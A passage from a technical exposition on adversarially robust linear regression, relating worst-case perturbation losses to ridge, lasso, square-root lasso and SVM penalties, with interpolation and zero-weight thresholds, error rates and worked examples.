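If $g$ and $h$ are both $\ell_2$ norms, the worst-case loss is $\|r\|_2+c\|\beta\|_2$. Limiting the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the same result. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so this adversary has fewer options, but it can still make the worst change because that change has rank one, and the two norms are equal for rank-one matrices. Bertsimas and Copenhaver credit El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) with the first study of this problem, known as robust least squares.

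Robust least squares has the same solutions as ridge regression, but not the same objective, because neither the error nor the penalty is squared. Setting the gradients of both problems to zero gives the conversion. A robust solution $\hat\beta$ with residuals $\hat r$ also solves ridge regression with

$$\lambda=\frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\|\hat r\|_2}{\|\hat\beta\|_2},$$

as long as neither norm is zero. As in the conversion between the two kinds of lasso, $\lambda$ depends on the solution.

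Changing $h$ to the $\ell_1$ norm gives the column-wise adversary of Xu and colleagues, and so the square-root lasso. A matrix maps every $w$ to a vector of $\ell_2$ norm at most $c\|w\|_1$ exactly when each of its columns has $\ell_2$ norm at most $c$. Xu and colleagues also allow a different limit $c_j$ for each feature, which gives the penalty $\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$. The ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty therefore amounts to assuming the same absolute error limit for every feature, which makes sense only if the features are on a common scale.

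This adversary also helps explain why some weights are zero. The smallest change that makes feature $j$'s column $X_j$ orthogonal to the residuals $r$ has length $|X_j\cdot r|/\|r\|_2$. At the solution of the square-root lasso, the feature's weight is zero whenever this length is below the budget $c$, which means the adversary could erase the feature's remaining relation to the target.

Xu and colleagues show that a joint limit on the column lengths gives other penalties. If the list of column lengths must have norm at most $c$, in some norm that ignores signs and order, the penalty is $c$ times the dual of that norm. When two adversaries act together, their penalties add, so a column-wise budget plus a Frobenius budget gives a version of the elastic net, which combines $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties. Bertsimas and Copenhaver state the elastic net result with a limit on every entry instead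 of on every column. This is wrong by their own analysis, because an entrywise limit with this loss does not give an exact $\ell_1$ penalty.

For classification, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the hinge loss, $\max(1-\text{margin},\,0)$. Support vector machines minimize this loss plus a penalty on the weights. The adversary may change any examples it likes, provided that the norms of all the changes sum to at most $c$. If the training data are not separable, then for every $\beta$ the highest total hinge loss is

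$$\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(1-y_i(\beta\cdot x_i),\,0\big)+c\,\|\beta\|_* .$$

A change of size $t_i$ lowers the margin of example $i$ by at most $t_i\|\beta\|_*$ and raises its hinge loss by at most the same amount, so the total loss can rise by at most $c\|\beta\|_*$. Because the data are not separable, every classifier leaves at least one example with a margin of zero or less. Any drop in that example's margin raises its hinge loss by the same amount, so using the whole budget on it reaches the bound. An adversary that may change only one example, by up to $c$, therefore causes exactly as much loss as one that may divide $c$ among all the examples.

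The separability condition matters because, if the data are separable, some weights give every example a large margin. With all margins at least 3 and $c\|\beta\|_*=1$, the adversary cannot raise the hinge loss above zero, while the penalized objective equals 1. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the damage. Support vector machines often use a Gaussian kernel, which implicitly replaces each input with infinitely many features. Xu and colleagues note that the data are always separable with this kernel.

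They prefer a total budget to separate budgets because separate budgets let the adversary push every example in its worst direction at once. If each of $n$ examples may move by $c$, the changes can sum to $nc$, and the resulting penalty may be up to $n$ times as strong. This argument is sound for random errors in the training data, which rarely all point the wrong way. It is weaker for an attacker who changes inputs after training, who can use the full radius on every input. Separate budgets are the accurate model for that threat.

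The two budgets also lead to different losses when the total is the same. With margins of 2, 0.5 and −0.5 and $\|\beta\|_*=1$, the hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2. A total budget of 0.6 raises the sum to 2.6. Three separate budgets of 0.2 raise it only to 2.4, because the first example's loss stays at 0.

When each example has its own budget, adversarial training still adds a separate penalty if the loss is the absolute error. The worst-case perturbation raises every $|r_i|$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, whatever the residuals are, so the mean absolute error rises by the same amount. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the adversarial objective therefore equals the mean absolute error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty with $\lambda=\varepsilon$. This kind of equality does not hold for the squared error.

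| What the adversary may change | Loss | Highest loss | Corresponding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix, by a Frobenius norm of at most $c$ | $\lVert r\rVert_2$ | $\lVert r\rVert_2+c\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ | Same solutions as ridge |
| Each feature's column, by an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $c$ | $\lVert r\rVert_2$ | $\lVert r\rVert_2+c\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ | Square-root lasso |
| Any examples, by norms that sum to at most $c$ | Total hinge loss $H$ | $H+c\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ if the data are not separable | Norm-penalized support vector machine |
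| Each example, by a norm of at most $\varepsilon$ | $\sum_i\lvert r_i\rvert$ | $\sum_i\lvert r_i\rvert+n\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ | Least absolute deviations with a norm penalty |
| Each example, by a norm of at most $\varepsilon$ | $\sum_i r_i^2$ | $\sum_i(\lvert r_i\rvert+\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_*)^2$ | Adversarial training |

### Why separate budgets do not give the square-root lasso

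With an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the changes, the square-root lasso and adversarial training differ in a single term. Squaring the square-root lasso objective does not move its minimum, and it makes the two directly comparable. With $\lambda=\varepsilon$ the square-root lasso minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 ,$$

while the adversarial training loss, expanded earlier, is

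$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

The cross term contains the root mean square of the residuals in the square-root lasso and the mean of their absolute values in adversarial training.

Suppose two examples have residuals 3 and 1, and $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=1$. Adversarial training raises each residual by 1, so the squared errors sum to $4^2+2^2=20$. For the square-root lasso, the sum is $(\sqrt{10}+\sqrt2)^2\approx20.94$. The adversary behind the square-root lasso has the same total of squared changes, but it moves the first example by 1.34 times the radius and the second by 0.45 times. This produces a larger sum because squared error rises faster for the example with the larger residual.

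The mean absolute residual never exceeds the root mean square, so the square-root lasso objective is never the smaller of the two. They are equal when all residuals have the same absolute value. If the residuals are roughly normally distributed, the mean absolute residual is about 0.8 times the root mean square. A few large residuals widen the gap. For residuals of 10, 0, 0 and 0, the root mean square is 5 and the mean absolute residual is 2.5, so one badly fitted example strengthens the penalty twice as much in the square-root lasso.

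Bertsimas and Copenhaver determine in general when a worst-case problem equals a penalized one. An adversary affects the loss only through the shifts $u=\Delta\beta$ in the predictions, one for each example. For the adversaries they consider, the possible shifts fill a ball $\|u\|_p\le c\,h(\beta)$. Setting $p=1$ limits the sum of the shifts' sizes, $p=2$ limits the sum of their squares, and $p=\infty$ limits each shift separately. Suppose the loss is the $\ell_q$ norm of the residuals and there are at least two examples. Then the worst-case loss equals the loss plus a penalty, whatever the residuals and weights, if and only if $q$ is 1, $p$ or $\infty$.

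When $q=p$, the worst shifts can be proportional to the residuals, as in the proof for operator norms. When $q=1$, a shift in the harmful direction raises the loss by the size of the shift, whichever example it affects. When $q=\infty$, only the largest error counts, and the adversary can use its budget on that example. In every other case, the shifts that are largest in the $\ell_q$ norm point in a few fixed directions, and the two objectives agree only for residual vectors along those directions. Squared error with separate budgets is one of these cases, with $q=2$ and $p=\infty$.

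What remains in that case is a pair of bounds. Write $R$ for the root mean square residual and $A$ for the square root of the adversarial training loss. Then

$$R+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}\|\beta\|_*\ \le\ A\ \le\ R+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_* .$$

Bertsimas and Copenhaver stress that the gap can be large when there are many examples, since the two penalties differ by a factor of 100 with 10,000 examples. But the lower bound is close only if one residual is much larger than all the others. For the residuals 3 and 1, the bounds are 2.94 and 3.24, and $A$ is 3.16, which is closer to the upper bound. For ordinary data, the upper bound, which is the square-root lasso, is usually the better approximation.

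### A family that connects the two

Distributionally robust regression contains both methods as special cases. It treats the training set as a probability distribution with mass $1/n$ on each example, and minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution within a given distance of it. A common choice of distance is the $p$-Wasserstein distance, which is defined by moving the mass of one distribution to form the other. For finite $p$, it is the $p$-th root of the smallest possible average of $t^p$, where $t$ is the distance each unit of mass moves. For $p=\infty$, it is the smallest possible maximum distance that any mass moves.

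Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, let the mass move in the inputs but not in the targets. They prove that for squared error, a radius $\varepsilon$ and any $p$ from 2 to $\infty$, the worst expected loss is

$$\max_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge0,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p .$$

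This is the adversarial training loss when the adversary chooses a separate budget $t_i$ for each example, subject to a limit on the average $p$-th power of the budgets. As $p$ tends to $\infty$, the limit becomes $t_i\le\varepsilon$ for every example, which gives ordinary adversarial training. At $p=2$, the adversary's best budgets are proportional to the residuals, and the maximum is $(R+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the input perturbations, this maximum is the square of the square-root lasso objective.

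For residuals 3 and 1, the budgets become more equal as $p$ grows. The table again sets $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=1$ and gives the budgets as multiples of $\varepsilon$.

| $p$ | Budget for residual 3 | Budget for residual 1 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square-root lasso) | 1.34 | 0.45 | 20.94 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 20.40 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 20.15 |
| $\infty$ (adversarial training) | 1 | 1 | 20 |

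An adversary that perturbs a distribution, rather than a list of examples, can split the mass of one example and move the parts by different distances. For $p\ge2$ this brings no gain, because the loss $(|r_i|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2$ is a concave function of the transport cost $t^p$, so moving all of the example's mass the same distance does at least as well. For $p<2$ the squared error grows faster than the transport cost, so the adversary can move a tiny fraction of the mass extremely far, and the worst-case expected loss is infinite for any nonzero weights. The family therefore starts at $p=2$.

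Earlier papers had established the formula at the two ends of the family, and one had shown that it is a lower bound on the worst expected loss. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the formula equals the worst expected loss for the whole range. They also bound the prediction error on the training inputs, and the bounds shrink with $n$ at the same rate for every $p$. Their simulations with $p$ equal to 2, 3, 6 and $\infty$ follow those rates. Upper bounds cannot rule out differences between the methods, so the paper leaves open whether the choice of $p$ matters for some data sets.

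### When adversarial training has the same solution as ridge or the lasso

Adversarial training on squared error can have the same solution as a penalized problem, even though the objectives differ. The equivalence can fail because the cross term in the adversarial objective contains the mean absolute residual, which changes with $\beta$. Under the conditions of Ribeiro and colleagues, this mean stays constant near the solution $\hat\beta$. They require nonnegative targets, features with mean zero, and $\|\hat\beta\|_*\le y_i/\|x_i\|$ for every example.

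The last condition implies $|\hat\beta\cdot x_i|\le\|\hat\beta\|_*\|x_i\|\le y_i$, so no prediction exceeds its target and no residual is negative. The absolute values then disappear from the mean:

$$\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|=\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)=\bar y-\beta\cdot\bar x=\bar y ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean target and $\bar x$, the mean input, is zero. Around the solution, the adversarial training loss therefore equals

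$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\bar y\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 ,$$

which is the mean squared error plus a penalty that depends only on the norm of the weights. Both functions are convex and they agree near $\hat\beta$, provided that no residual there is exactly zero. A minimum of one is then also a minimum of the other.

For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary the penalty increases with $\|\beta\|_1$, so the problem has the same solution as the lasso with a suitable $\lambda$. For an $\ell_2$ adversary the same reasoning leads to ridge regression. Comparing gradients gives $\lambda$ once the solution is known:

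$$\lambda_{\text{lasso}}=2\varepsilon\big(\bar y+\varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|_1\big),\qquad \lambda_{\text{ridge}}=\varepsilon^2+\frac{\varepsilon\bar y}{\|\hat\beta\|_2}.$$

For a single feature with values −1 and 1 and targets 2 and 4, least squares without a constant term gives a weight of 1. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives 0.693, and so does the lasso with $\lambda\approx0.614$.

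These conditions cannot hold in a model that fits a constant term, unless it fits every example exactly. If all residuals were positive, raising the constant would reduce them all and lower the loss, so the solution must have residuals of both signs. A more general theorem by Ribeiro and colleagues covers mixed signs. Let $s_i$ be the sign of residual $i$ at the solution. If $\sum_i s_ix_i=0$ and no residual is zero, then the mean absolute residual near the solution is $\frac1n\sum_i s_iy_i$, which does not depend on $\beta$. The same argument then applies with this number in place of $\bar y$.

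Without such a condition, the adversarial solution can differ from the ridge solution for every $\lambda$. Suppose the data are two examples with inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with target 1, and the adversary is $\ell_2$ with $\varepsilon=1$. Adversarial training without a constant term gives the weights $(4/13,\,3/13)$. Ridge regression gives the first weight only at $\lambda=1.25$ and the second only at $\lambda\approx1.67$, so no ridge solution matches. Both residuals are positive, so the inputs multiplied by the signs of their residuals sum to $(2,1)$, not zero.

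This example confirms Bertsimas and Copenhaver's claim that the two problems may have no solution in common. Their own example, with a single weight, inputs 2, 1 and 0, and targets all equal to 1, does not establish it. They state that the worst-case solution is 3/5 at every budget $c$, but the correct solution is $(3-c)/(5+c^2)$ for $c$ below 3. It lies between 0 and 3/5, as do all solutions of the penalized problem.

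Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the signed inputs $s_ix_i$ approximately cancel in large samples if the inputs have a symmetric distribution with mean zero. Flipping the sign of such an input does not change its distribution, so the average of $s_ix_i$ should tend to zero. This assumes that the signs are independent of the inputs, which is not true in general. For example, if the targets equal a single feature with values ±1 and the fitted weight is 0.5, every residual has the same sign as its input, so every $s_ix_i$ equals 1. The approximation is better when noise in the targets accounts for most of the residuals. For Gaussian inputs and noise, the solutions match even without cancellation, because on average the leftover sum points along the gradient of the squared error and only changes the matching $\lambda$.

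Ribeiro and colleagues also compare the methods on the Diabetes data set, which has 442 patients, 10 variables (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements) and a measure of disease progression as the target. They plot each weight against the $\ell_1$ norm of the solution as $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$ varies. The curves for the lasso and for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training are almost indistinguishable, and both methods set some weights to zero. The curves remain very similar where the weights are too large for the conditions on the predictions to hold. Ridge and $\ell_2$ adversarial training also have similar curves when plotted against $1/\lambda$ and $1/\varepsilon$, except that a large enough $\varepsilon$ sets all the weights to exactly zero, which ridge does not do at any finite $\lambda$.

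The lasso plots align the solutions by their norm, so they show that adversarial training and the lasso pass through nearly the same weight vectors, but not which $\lambda$ corresponds to which $\varepsilon$. The comparison is visual, and the data set has 44 times as many examples as features. When there are more features than examples, the paths differ at small $\varepsilon$, because adversarial training fits the training data exactly over a range of $\varepsilon$, whereas the lasso and ridge do so only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

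## Choosing the radius in linear regression

When a linear model has more features than training examples, the effect of adversarial training depends on where the radius $\varepsilon$ falls relative to two thresholds, which one can compute from the data before training. Up to the lower threshold, training fits every example exactly. Only between the two thresholds does it return shrunken weights similar to ridge or lasso solutions, and from the upper threshold on, it sets every weight to zero. With more examples than features, an exact fit is usually impossible. In that case there is no lower threshold, and the solution approaches least squares as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

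### The interpolation threshold

With more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Their residuals are zero, so their adversarial loss is $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. Among them, the minimum-norm interpolator $\beta_{\text{int}}$ has the lowest loss because it has the smallest dual norm ($\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ adversary, $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ one). Weights that don't fit the data exactly can have a lower loss only if their norm is small enough to outweigh their training error.

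Ribeiro and colleagues measure that trade with a vector $\alpha$ that has one entry per example and solves

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \alpha\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|X^\top\alpha\|\le1 ,$$

where the norm is the one that limits the input changes. The maximum equals $\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_*$, and the size of $\alpha_i$ is the rate at which the norm can fall when the model misses target $i$. If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator minimizes the adversarial loss exactly when

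$$0<\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

Their proof uses subgradients, but a short chain of inequalities is enough to show that no other weights do better up to the threshold. Take any $\beta$ with residuals $r$, so that $y=X\beta+r$. Then

$$\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_*=\alpha\cdot y=(X^\top\alpha)\cdot\beta+\alpha\cdot r\ \le\ \|\beta\|_*+\max_i|\alpha_i|\sum_i|r_i| ,$$

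which limits how much norm a given misfit can save. It follows that

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_*+\Big(\frac1n-\varepsilon\max_i|\alpha_i|\Big)\sum_i|r_i| .$$

Up to the threshold, the bracket is nonnegative, so the left side is at least $\varepsilon\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_*$. The mean of squares is at least the square of the mean, so the adversarial loss of $\beta$ is at least $\varepsilon^2\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_*^2$, the loss of the interpolator. Above the threshold, missing the example with the largest $|\alpha_i|$ by a tiny amount reduces the total loss, because the miss adds less loss than the smaller norm removes across all $n$ examples.

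If several vectors $\alpha$ reach the maximum, the right choice is the one whose largest entry is smallest, as Stefansson and colleagues make explicit. For an $\ell_2$ adversary, $\alpha$ can be computed directly as $(XX^\top)^{-1}y$ divided by $\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_2$, where $\beta_{\text{int}}=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, $\alpha$ is found by solving a linear program.

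In the $\ell_\infty$ case with $d$ features, a rough estimate places $n\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ between the smallest singular value of $X$ divided by $\sqrt d$ and the largest multiplied by $\sqrt d$. That range is often too wide to help. A second bound from Ribeiro and colleagues, $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_*\le\frac1n\sum_i|y_i|$, is more useful. It means that at the threshold radius $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$, the worst-case perturbation shifts each of the interpolator's predictions by at most the mean absolute target.

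*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), where the interpolation result first appeared, states that any radius below the smallest nonzero entry of $X$, in absolute value, leads to interpolation. This shortcut is wrong. If $X$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, that entry is 1, but the true $\ell_\infty$ threshold is 0.5. The paper's main claim, that a positive threshold exists, still holds.

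### The zero threshold

At $\beta=0$ the residuals are the targets themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that zero weights minimize the adversarial loss exactly when

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \varepsilon_{\text{zero}}=\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\sum_i|y_i|} .$$

The formula comes from comparing two slopes. A small step of dual norm $t$ away from zero, in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, to first order lowers that error by $\frac{2t}{n}\|X^\top y\|$ and raises the adversarial part of the loss by $\frac{2t}{n}\varepsilon\sum_i|y_i|$. If the increase is at least as large as the decrease, no small step from zero lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no larger step does either.

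This threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{zero}}$, never exceeds the norm of the largest input, because an adversary with that radius could replace every input by zero. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, standardized features and a centered target, $\varepsilon_{\text{zero}}$ is the largest absolute correlation between a feature and the target, times the ratio of the target's root mean square to its mean absolute value. That ratio is about 1.25 for roughly normal targets. If no feature has an absolute correlation above 0.4 with such a target, any radius above about 0.5 standard deviations sets every coefficient to zero.

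The lasso has a zero threshold too, at $\lambda=\frac2n\|X^\top y\|_\infty$.

### A worked example

Let the inputs be the rows of the 2×2 identity matrix, so that each example has its own feature, let the targets be $y=(2,1)$, and let the adversary be $\ell_\infty$. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(|2-\beta_1|+\varepsilon s\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(|1-\beta_2|+\varepsilon s\big)^2,\qquad s=|\beta_1|+|\beta_2| .$$

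The only exact fit is $(2,1)$, with $\ell_1$ norm 3. Under the constraints $|\alpha_1|\le1$ and $|\alpha_2|\le1$, the maximum of $2\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ is 3, at $\alpha=(1,1)$, so $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}=1/(2\cdot1)=0.5$. The largest entry of $X^\top y$ is 2 and the absolute values of the targets sum to 3, so $\varepsilon_{\text{zero}}=2/3$.

To see what happens at 0.5, lower both weights by the same amount $t$. Both residuals become $t$ and $s$ becomes $3-2t$, so each bracket in the loss equals

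$$t+\varepsilon(3-2t)=3\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,t .$$

Below $\varepsilon=0.5$ this rises with $t$, and the exact fit is best. Above 0.5 it falls with $t$, and keeps falling until the second weight reaches zero at $t=1$. The solution therefore leaps from $(2,1)$ to $(1,0)$. From there on the second weight stays at zero, and setting the derivative in the first weight to zero gives

$$\beta_1=\frac{2-3\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2},$$

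which falls from 1 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ to 0 at $\varepsilon=2/3$.

| Adversarial training | Weights | Lasso | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.3$ | (2, 1) | $\lambda=0.25$ | (1.75, 0.75) |
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | every point from (2, 1) to (1, 0) | $\lambda=0.5$ | (1.5, 0.5) |
| just above 0.5 | (1, 0) | $\lambda=1$ | (1, 0) |
| $\varepsilon=0.6$ | (0.385, 0) | $\lambda\approx1.615$ | (0.385, 0) |
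| $\varepsilon=2/3$ or more | (0, 0) | $\lambda=2$ or more | (0, 0) |

The lasso lowers each weight by $\lambda$ until it reaches zero, so its path runs continuously through all the points that adversarial training skips. Those points are solutions of adversarial training only at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where they all tie. Tuning $\varepsilon$ therefore cannot reliably produce the lasso solution $(1.5,0.5)$, because at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the solver may return any of the tied points.

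Ridge and the lasso interpolate only in the limit $\lambda\to0$ because the squared error is flat at a residual of zero. A small misfit barely increases it, so any positive $\lambda$ causes some misfit. (The lasso's limit needs some care, since its solution may not be unique when there are more features than examples.) Adversarial training adds the cross term $2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|$, which has a kink at zero, so even a small misfit increases this term in proportion to its size. The lasso sets weights to exactly zero by the same mechanism, with the kink in the weights instead of the residuals.

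Ribeiro and colleagues describe the start of interpolation as an abrupt transition, and explain it with a single training example. In that case both thresholds equal the norm of the input, so the solution goes straight from an exact fit to zero. In general, though, the inequalities above imply that the solution can jump away from the exact fit at $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ only if all the entries of $\alpha$ have the same size, as they do in the worked example. If the second input $(0,1)$ is replaced by $(0,2)$, the exact fit becomes $(2,\,0.5)$ and $\alpha=(1,\,0.5)$. The threshold is still 0.5, but at $\varepsilon=0.55$ the weights have moved only to $(1.73,\,0.5)$, and the second example still has no error. Real data will nearly always behave this way. As the radius shrinks, the training error then falls continuously to exactly zero at a positive radius, which looks like a sudden drop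 on a logarithmic plot.

### Why a good radius does not depend on the noise level

The thresholds mark out the useful range without saying where in it to stop. Statistical theory gives one answer, for a model that should predict well. Suppose that the targets come from true weights $\theta$ plus noise, $y_i=\theta\cdot x_i+z_i$, and measure the prediction error of the fitted weights $\hat\beta$ by

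$$E=\frac1n\sum_i\big(\hat\beta\cdot x_i-\theta\cdot x_i\big)^2 .$$

This is the error on the original training inputs, compared with the noiseless targets. Ribeiro and colleagues put their bound for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training next to a known one for the lasso:

| | $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | $\varepsilon>3\,\lVert X^\top z\rVert_\infty/\lVert z\rVert_1$ | $\lambda>3\,\lVert X^\top z\rVert_\infty/n$ |
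| Bound on $E$ | $8\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1\big(\tfrac1n\lVert z\rVert_1+10\,\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1\big)$ | $8\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ |
| Choice for normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ | proportional to $M\sqrt{\log d/n}$ | proportional to $\sigma M\sqrt{\log d/n}$ |

Here $M$ is the largest absolute entry of $X$. Both conditions require a penalty strong enough to outweigh the chance correlation between the noise and the features, $\|X^\top z\|_\infty$. If the noise doubles, this quantity doubles, so the lasso's $\lambda$ must double too. In the condition on $\varepsilon$, the denominator also doubles, so the ratio does not change.

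The cross term again explains why, because it acts like a lasso penalty with weight $2\varepsilon$ times the mean absolute residual. Near the true weights, the residuals are approximately the noise, so the effective $\lambda$ is about $2\varepsilon\cdot0.8\sigma$ for normal noise. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is 0.16 when $\sigma=1$ and 0.8 when $\sigma=5$. The penalty therefore scales with the noise without a separate estimate of $\sigma$, as in the square-root lasso.

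Multiplying every target by 10 multiplies the solution of adversarial training by exactly 10 and does not change either threshold. For the lasso solution to scale the same way, $\lambda$ must also be multiplied by 10, so a $\lambda$ tuned on prices in euros is wrong for the same prices in cents.

The radius still scales with the units of the features, through $M$, and its constant depends on the shape of the noise. The bound also contains a term, $80\,\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_1^2$, that does not depend on the noise. A radius chosen without regard to $\sigma$ still shrinks the weights when the data are nearly noiseless, while a lasso tuned to a small $\sigma$ would hardly shrink them. At a fixed noise level, the noise-free term matters less as $n$ grows, because it falls like $1/n$ and the rest of the bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

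For large $n$, any radius that meets the condition is above the interpolation threshold. Below the threshold, the solution is the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits the noise exactly, so its error $E$ is the mean squared noise. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows but the mean squared noise does not, so the bound would eventually fail for such a radius.

The recommended radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but an attacker's budget doesn't depend on how much data the defender collects. The theory therefore covers adversarial training as a regularizer for noisy data, not as a defense against attacks of a given size.

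### A faster rate when few features matter

Without further assumptions on the inputs, the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is the best that the lasso can guarantee. Two assumptions improve the guarantee, and Xie and Huo (2024) show in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training benefits just as the lasso does. The first assumption is that only $s$ of the $d$ true weights are nonzero. The second, the restricted eigenvalue condition, is that $\|Xv\|_2/\sqrt n \ge \gamma\|v\|_2$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ that has at least a quarter of its $\ell_1$ norm on some $s$ coordinates. This rules out nearly redundant features, whose effects could cancel, making it impossible to distinguish them from the data.

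If the root mean square of each feature is at most 1, they recommend the radius

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4}{\sqrt{2/\pi-1/10}}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}\approx5.5\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},$$

again without $\sigma$. With high probability the error $E$ is then at most a constant times $s\log d/n$. No method can do better on all problems with $s$ nonzero weights, apart from the logarithmic factor. Ribeiro and colleagues had proved only the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, without using sparsity.

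The theory gives an informative rate but uninformative constants. Xie and Huo's simulation has 500 features, eight nonzero weights between 0.1 and 1.05, noise of standard deviation 0.1, and between 50 and 400 examples. At 400 examples, their error bound is more than a thousand times the largest possible error of a model that always predicts zero. The recommended radius is 0.68. By the formula for $\varepsilon_{\text{zero}}$, this radius sets every coefficient to zero unless some feature has a correlation of about 0.54 or more with the target. In the simulation, they kept only the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling of the radius. The slope of error against sample size on a log-log plot was close to −1, as the theory predicts.

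An adversary with a separate $\ell_2$ budget for each group of features leads to a penalty on the sum of the groups' $\ell_2$ norms. This penalty suits problems in which relevant features come in known groups, such as genes in one pathway. If $g$ of $L$ groups matter and contain $k$ features in total, the error is of order $(k+g\log L)/n$. In the simulation, the eight nonzero weights fill two of 125 groups of four, so this expression is about $18/n$, compared with about $50/n$ for $s\log d/n$. The group version had lower error at every sample size, but the design favours it because the groups match the true weights perfectly.

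### Thresholds and rates between adversarial training and the square-root lasso

Stefansson and colleagues extend all of these results to the family of distributionally robust regressions that runs from the square-root lasso at $p=2$ to adversarial training at $p=\infty$. The zero threshold becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\text{zero}}=\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{n}\Big/\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|y_i|^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

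The denominator is the mean absolute target for adversarial training and the root mean square target for the square-root lasso, so the square-root lasso reaches zero first as $\varepsilon$ grows. In the example with $y=(2,1)$, the square-root lasso reaches zero at $\varepsilon=0.63$ and adversarial training at $\varepsilon=0.67$.

The interpolation threshold, by contrast, is the same for every $p>2$ and rises to $1/(\sqrt n\,\|\alpha\|_2)$ at $p=2$, the square-root lasso. If several $\alpha$ qualify, the threshold again uses the one with the smallest norm. For the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the threshold is 0.5 for every $p>2$ and 0.63 for the square-root lasso. When all residuals are zero and $p>2$, the adversary does best by giving every example the same budget, as in adversarial training. At $p=2$ every division of the budget is equally good, so the adversary can put all of it on the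 first example that the model misses, and a misfit then raises the worst-case loss more. As far as Stefansson and colleagues knew, no one had previously shown that the square-root lasso interpolates at a positive radius.

The error bounds carry over as well. The condition on the radius is

$$\varepsilon>\frac{2\|X^\top z\|}{n}\Big/\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|z_i|^q\Big)^{1/q},$$

which does not change when the noise grows by a constant factor. For adversarial training it gives $E\le6\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\|z\|_1+2\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$, with smaller constants than the 2023 bound and a weaker requirement on $\varepsilon$. Under the restricted eigenvalue condition the rate improves to $1/n$ for every $p$, although this bound grows with $s^2$ where Xie and Huo's grows with $s$.

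In their simulations, how fast the error fell depended on the inputs. With ten independent features, five of them with true weight 3, the error fell as $1/n$. With two features whose correlation approaches 1 as $n$ grows, which breaks the restricted eigenvalue condition, it fell only as $1/\sqrt n$. A third simulation, with 30 examples and 60 features, reproduced the thresholds. As the radius decreased, the square-root lasso began to interpolate first, and the methods with $p$ equal to 3, 6 and $\infty$ began together at a smaller radius.

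### Experiments on simulated data and wheat genomes

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the interpolation threshold on 60 simulated examples with 200 independent normal features and noise of standard deviation 1. As $\lambda$ decreased, the training error of ridge and the lasso fell steadily. With adversarial training, it fell to the limits of numerical precision at the threshold computed from $\alpha$, for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ adversaries. They found the same in four other settings, including random nonlinear features of the Diabetes data.

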